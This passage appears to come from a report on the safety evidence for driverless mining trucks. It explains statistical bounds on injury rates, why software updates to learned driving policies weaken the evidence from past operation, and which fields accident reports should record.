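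A claim of no lost-time injuries, like the one often attributed to Caterpillar, covers only injuries that keep someone away from work. A driver who is bruised but returns for the next shift would not count. A buyer should ask Caterpillar what distance and dates any such claim covers and how the company defines an injury.

Even if the claim is true, the distance driven limits what we can conclude from it. If a manufacturer's trucks have driven 300 million kilometres without a lost-time injury, the 3/n rule used for release tests puts the true rate below about one injury per 100 million kilometres, with 95% confidence. That would be an excellent record for a fixed system.

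The record would be much weaker evidence about a policy that has changed. If the current version has driven only 1 million of the 300 million kilometres, its own record shows only that the rate is below one injury per 333,000 kilometres, a bound 300 times weaker than the one for an unchanged policy. The other 299 million kilometres count only if the new version is at least as safe as the old ones, which is what the buyer wants to find out.

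Distance is also a poor measure of danger, because a truck cannot hurt anyone on an empty road. If the trucks came close to a person or a crewed vehicle once every 1,000 kilometres, they would have had 300,000 encounters in 300 million kilometres, and the upper bound on the injury rate would be one per 100,000 encounters. The current version would have had only 1,000 encounters, so its injury rate could be as high as one per 333 encounters.

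Counting hours of work instead gives a similar result. If each of the 1,070 driverless trucks in use worldwide in 2022 worked 6,000 hours a year, the fleet accumulated about 6.4 million hours that year. To show by experience alone that a system meets the failure rate ISO 10218 sets for most safety functions, it has to run for about 6.8 million hours without a dangerous failure. The whole fleet would have needed slightly more than a year to reach that total, with no changes to its software during that time.

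### What accident reports should record

Many reports contain too little information to connect an accident with a learned policy. On 24 July 2026, a worker died when a light vehicle and a haul truck collided at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland. The summary in RSHQ's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026), a regulator's alert issued the same day, does not say whether anyone was driving the truck. That omission is understandable in a first alert, but a final report should include this detail. The description of the 2018 robot death gives the worker's age and nearly every step before the accident, but not the software version.

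Searching written descriptions afterwards does not work well either. A keyword search of 91,957 US mining incidents from 2010 to 2020, reported by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, found 76 that seemed to involve automation. On closer reading, none involved automated mining equipment. One was about an automatic welding shield, and another was about automatic ventilation doors. A simple field for the machine's operating mode would have sorted these cases immediately.

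A site that keeps the logs described earlier can fill in the following fields with little extra work. Regulators would need to collect these fields in the same form from every site.

| Field | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Operating mode, and who was at the controls | Whether a person or the machine chose the movement |
| Policy version and settings | Which other machines had the same fault |
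| Date and time of the last update | Whether the accident followed a recent change |
| Last version that somebody approved, and who approved it | How far the policy had moved from the one that passed the tests |
| Whether training was running, and on what data | Whether later versions might repeat the fault |
| Safety settings, and which protections acted | Whether a limit was wrong, missing or too slow |
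| Lost connections and restarts in the previous hour | Whether the machine had just resumed work, as at Goonyella |
| People nearby, and what they knew about recent changes | Whether someone was relying on old behaviour, like the water cart driver |

The update date alone could reveal a pattern that investigators would miss by looking at each near miss separately. Suppose a fleet receives a new version every 30 days, and 12 of its 40 recorded near misses happen in the three days after an update. If updates made no difference, about four would happen in that period, and 12 or more would be very unlikely.

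Regulators would also need the number of hours that each version worked near people. If version 208 has three injuries in 3 million hours and version 212 has one in 20,000, the newer version's injury rate is 50 times as high, although one injury is too few to be sure. From the injury counts alone, the newer version would look safer. Operators have to report the hours regularly, since an accident report covers only the machine that hurt someone.
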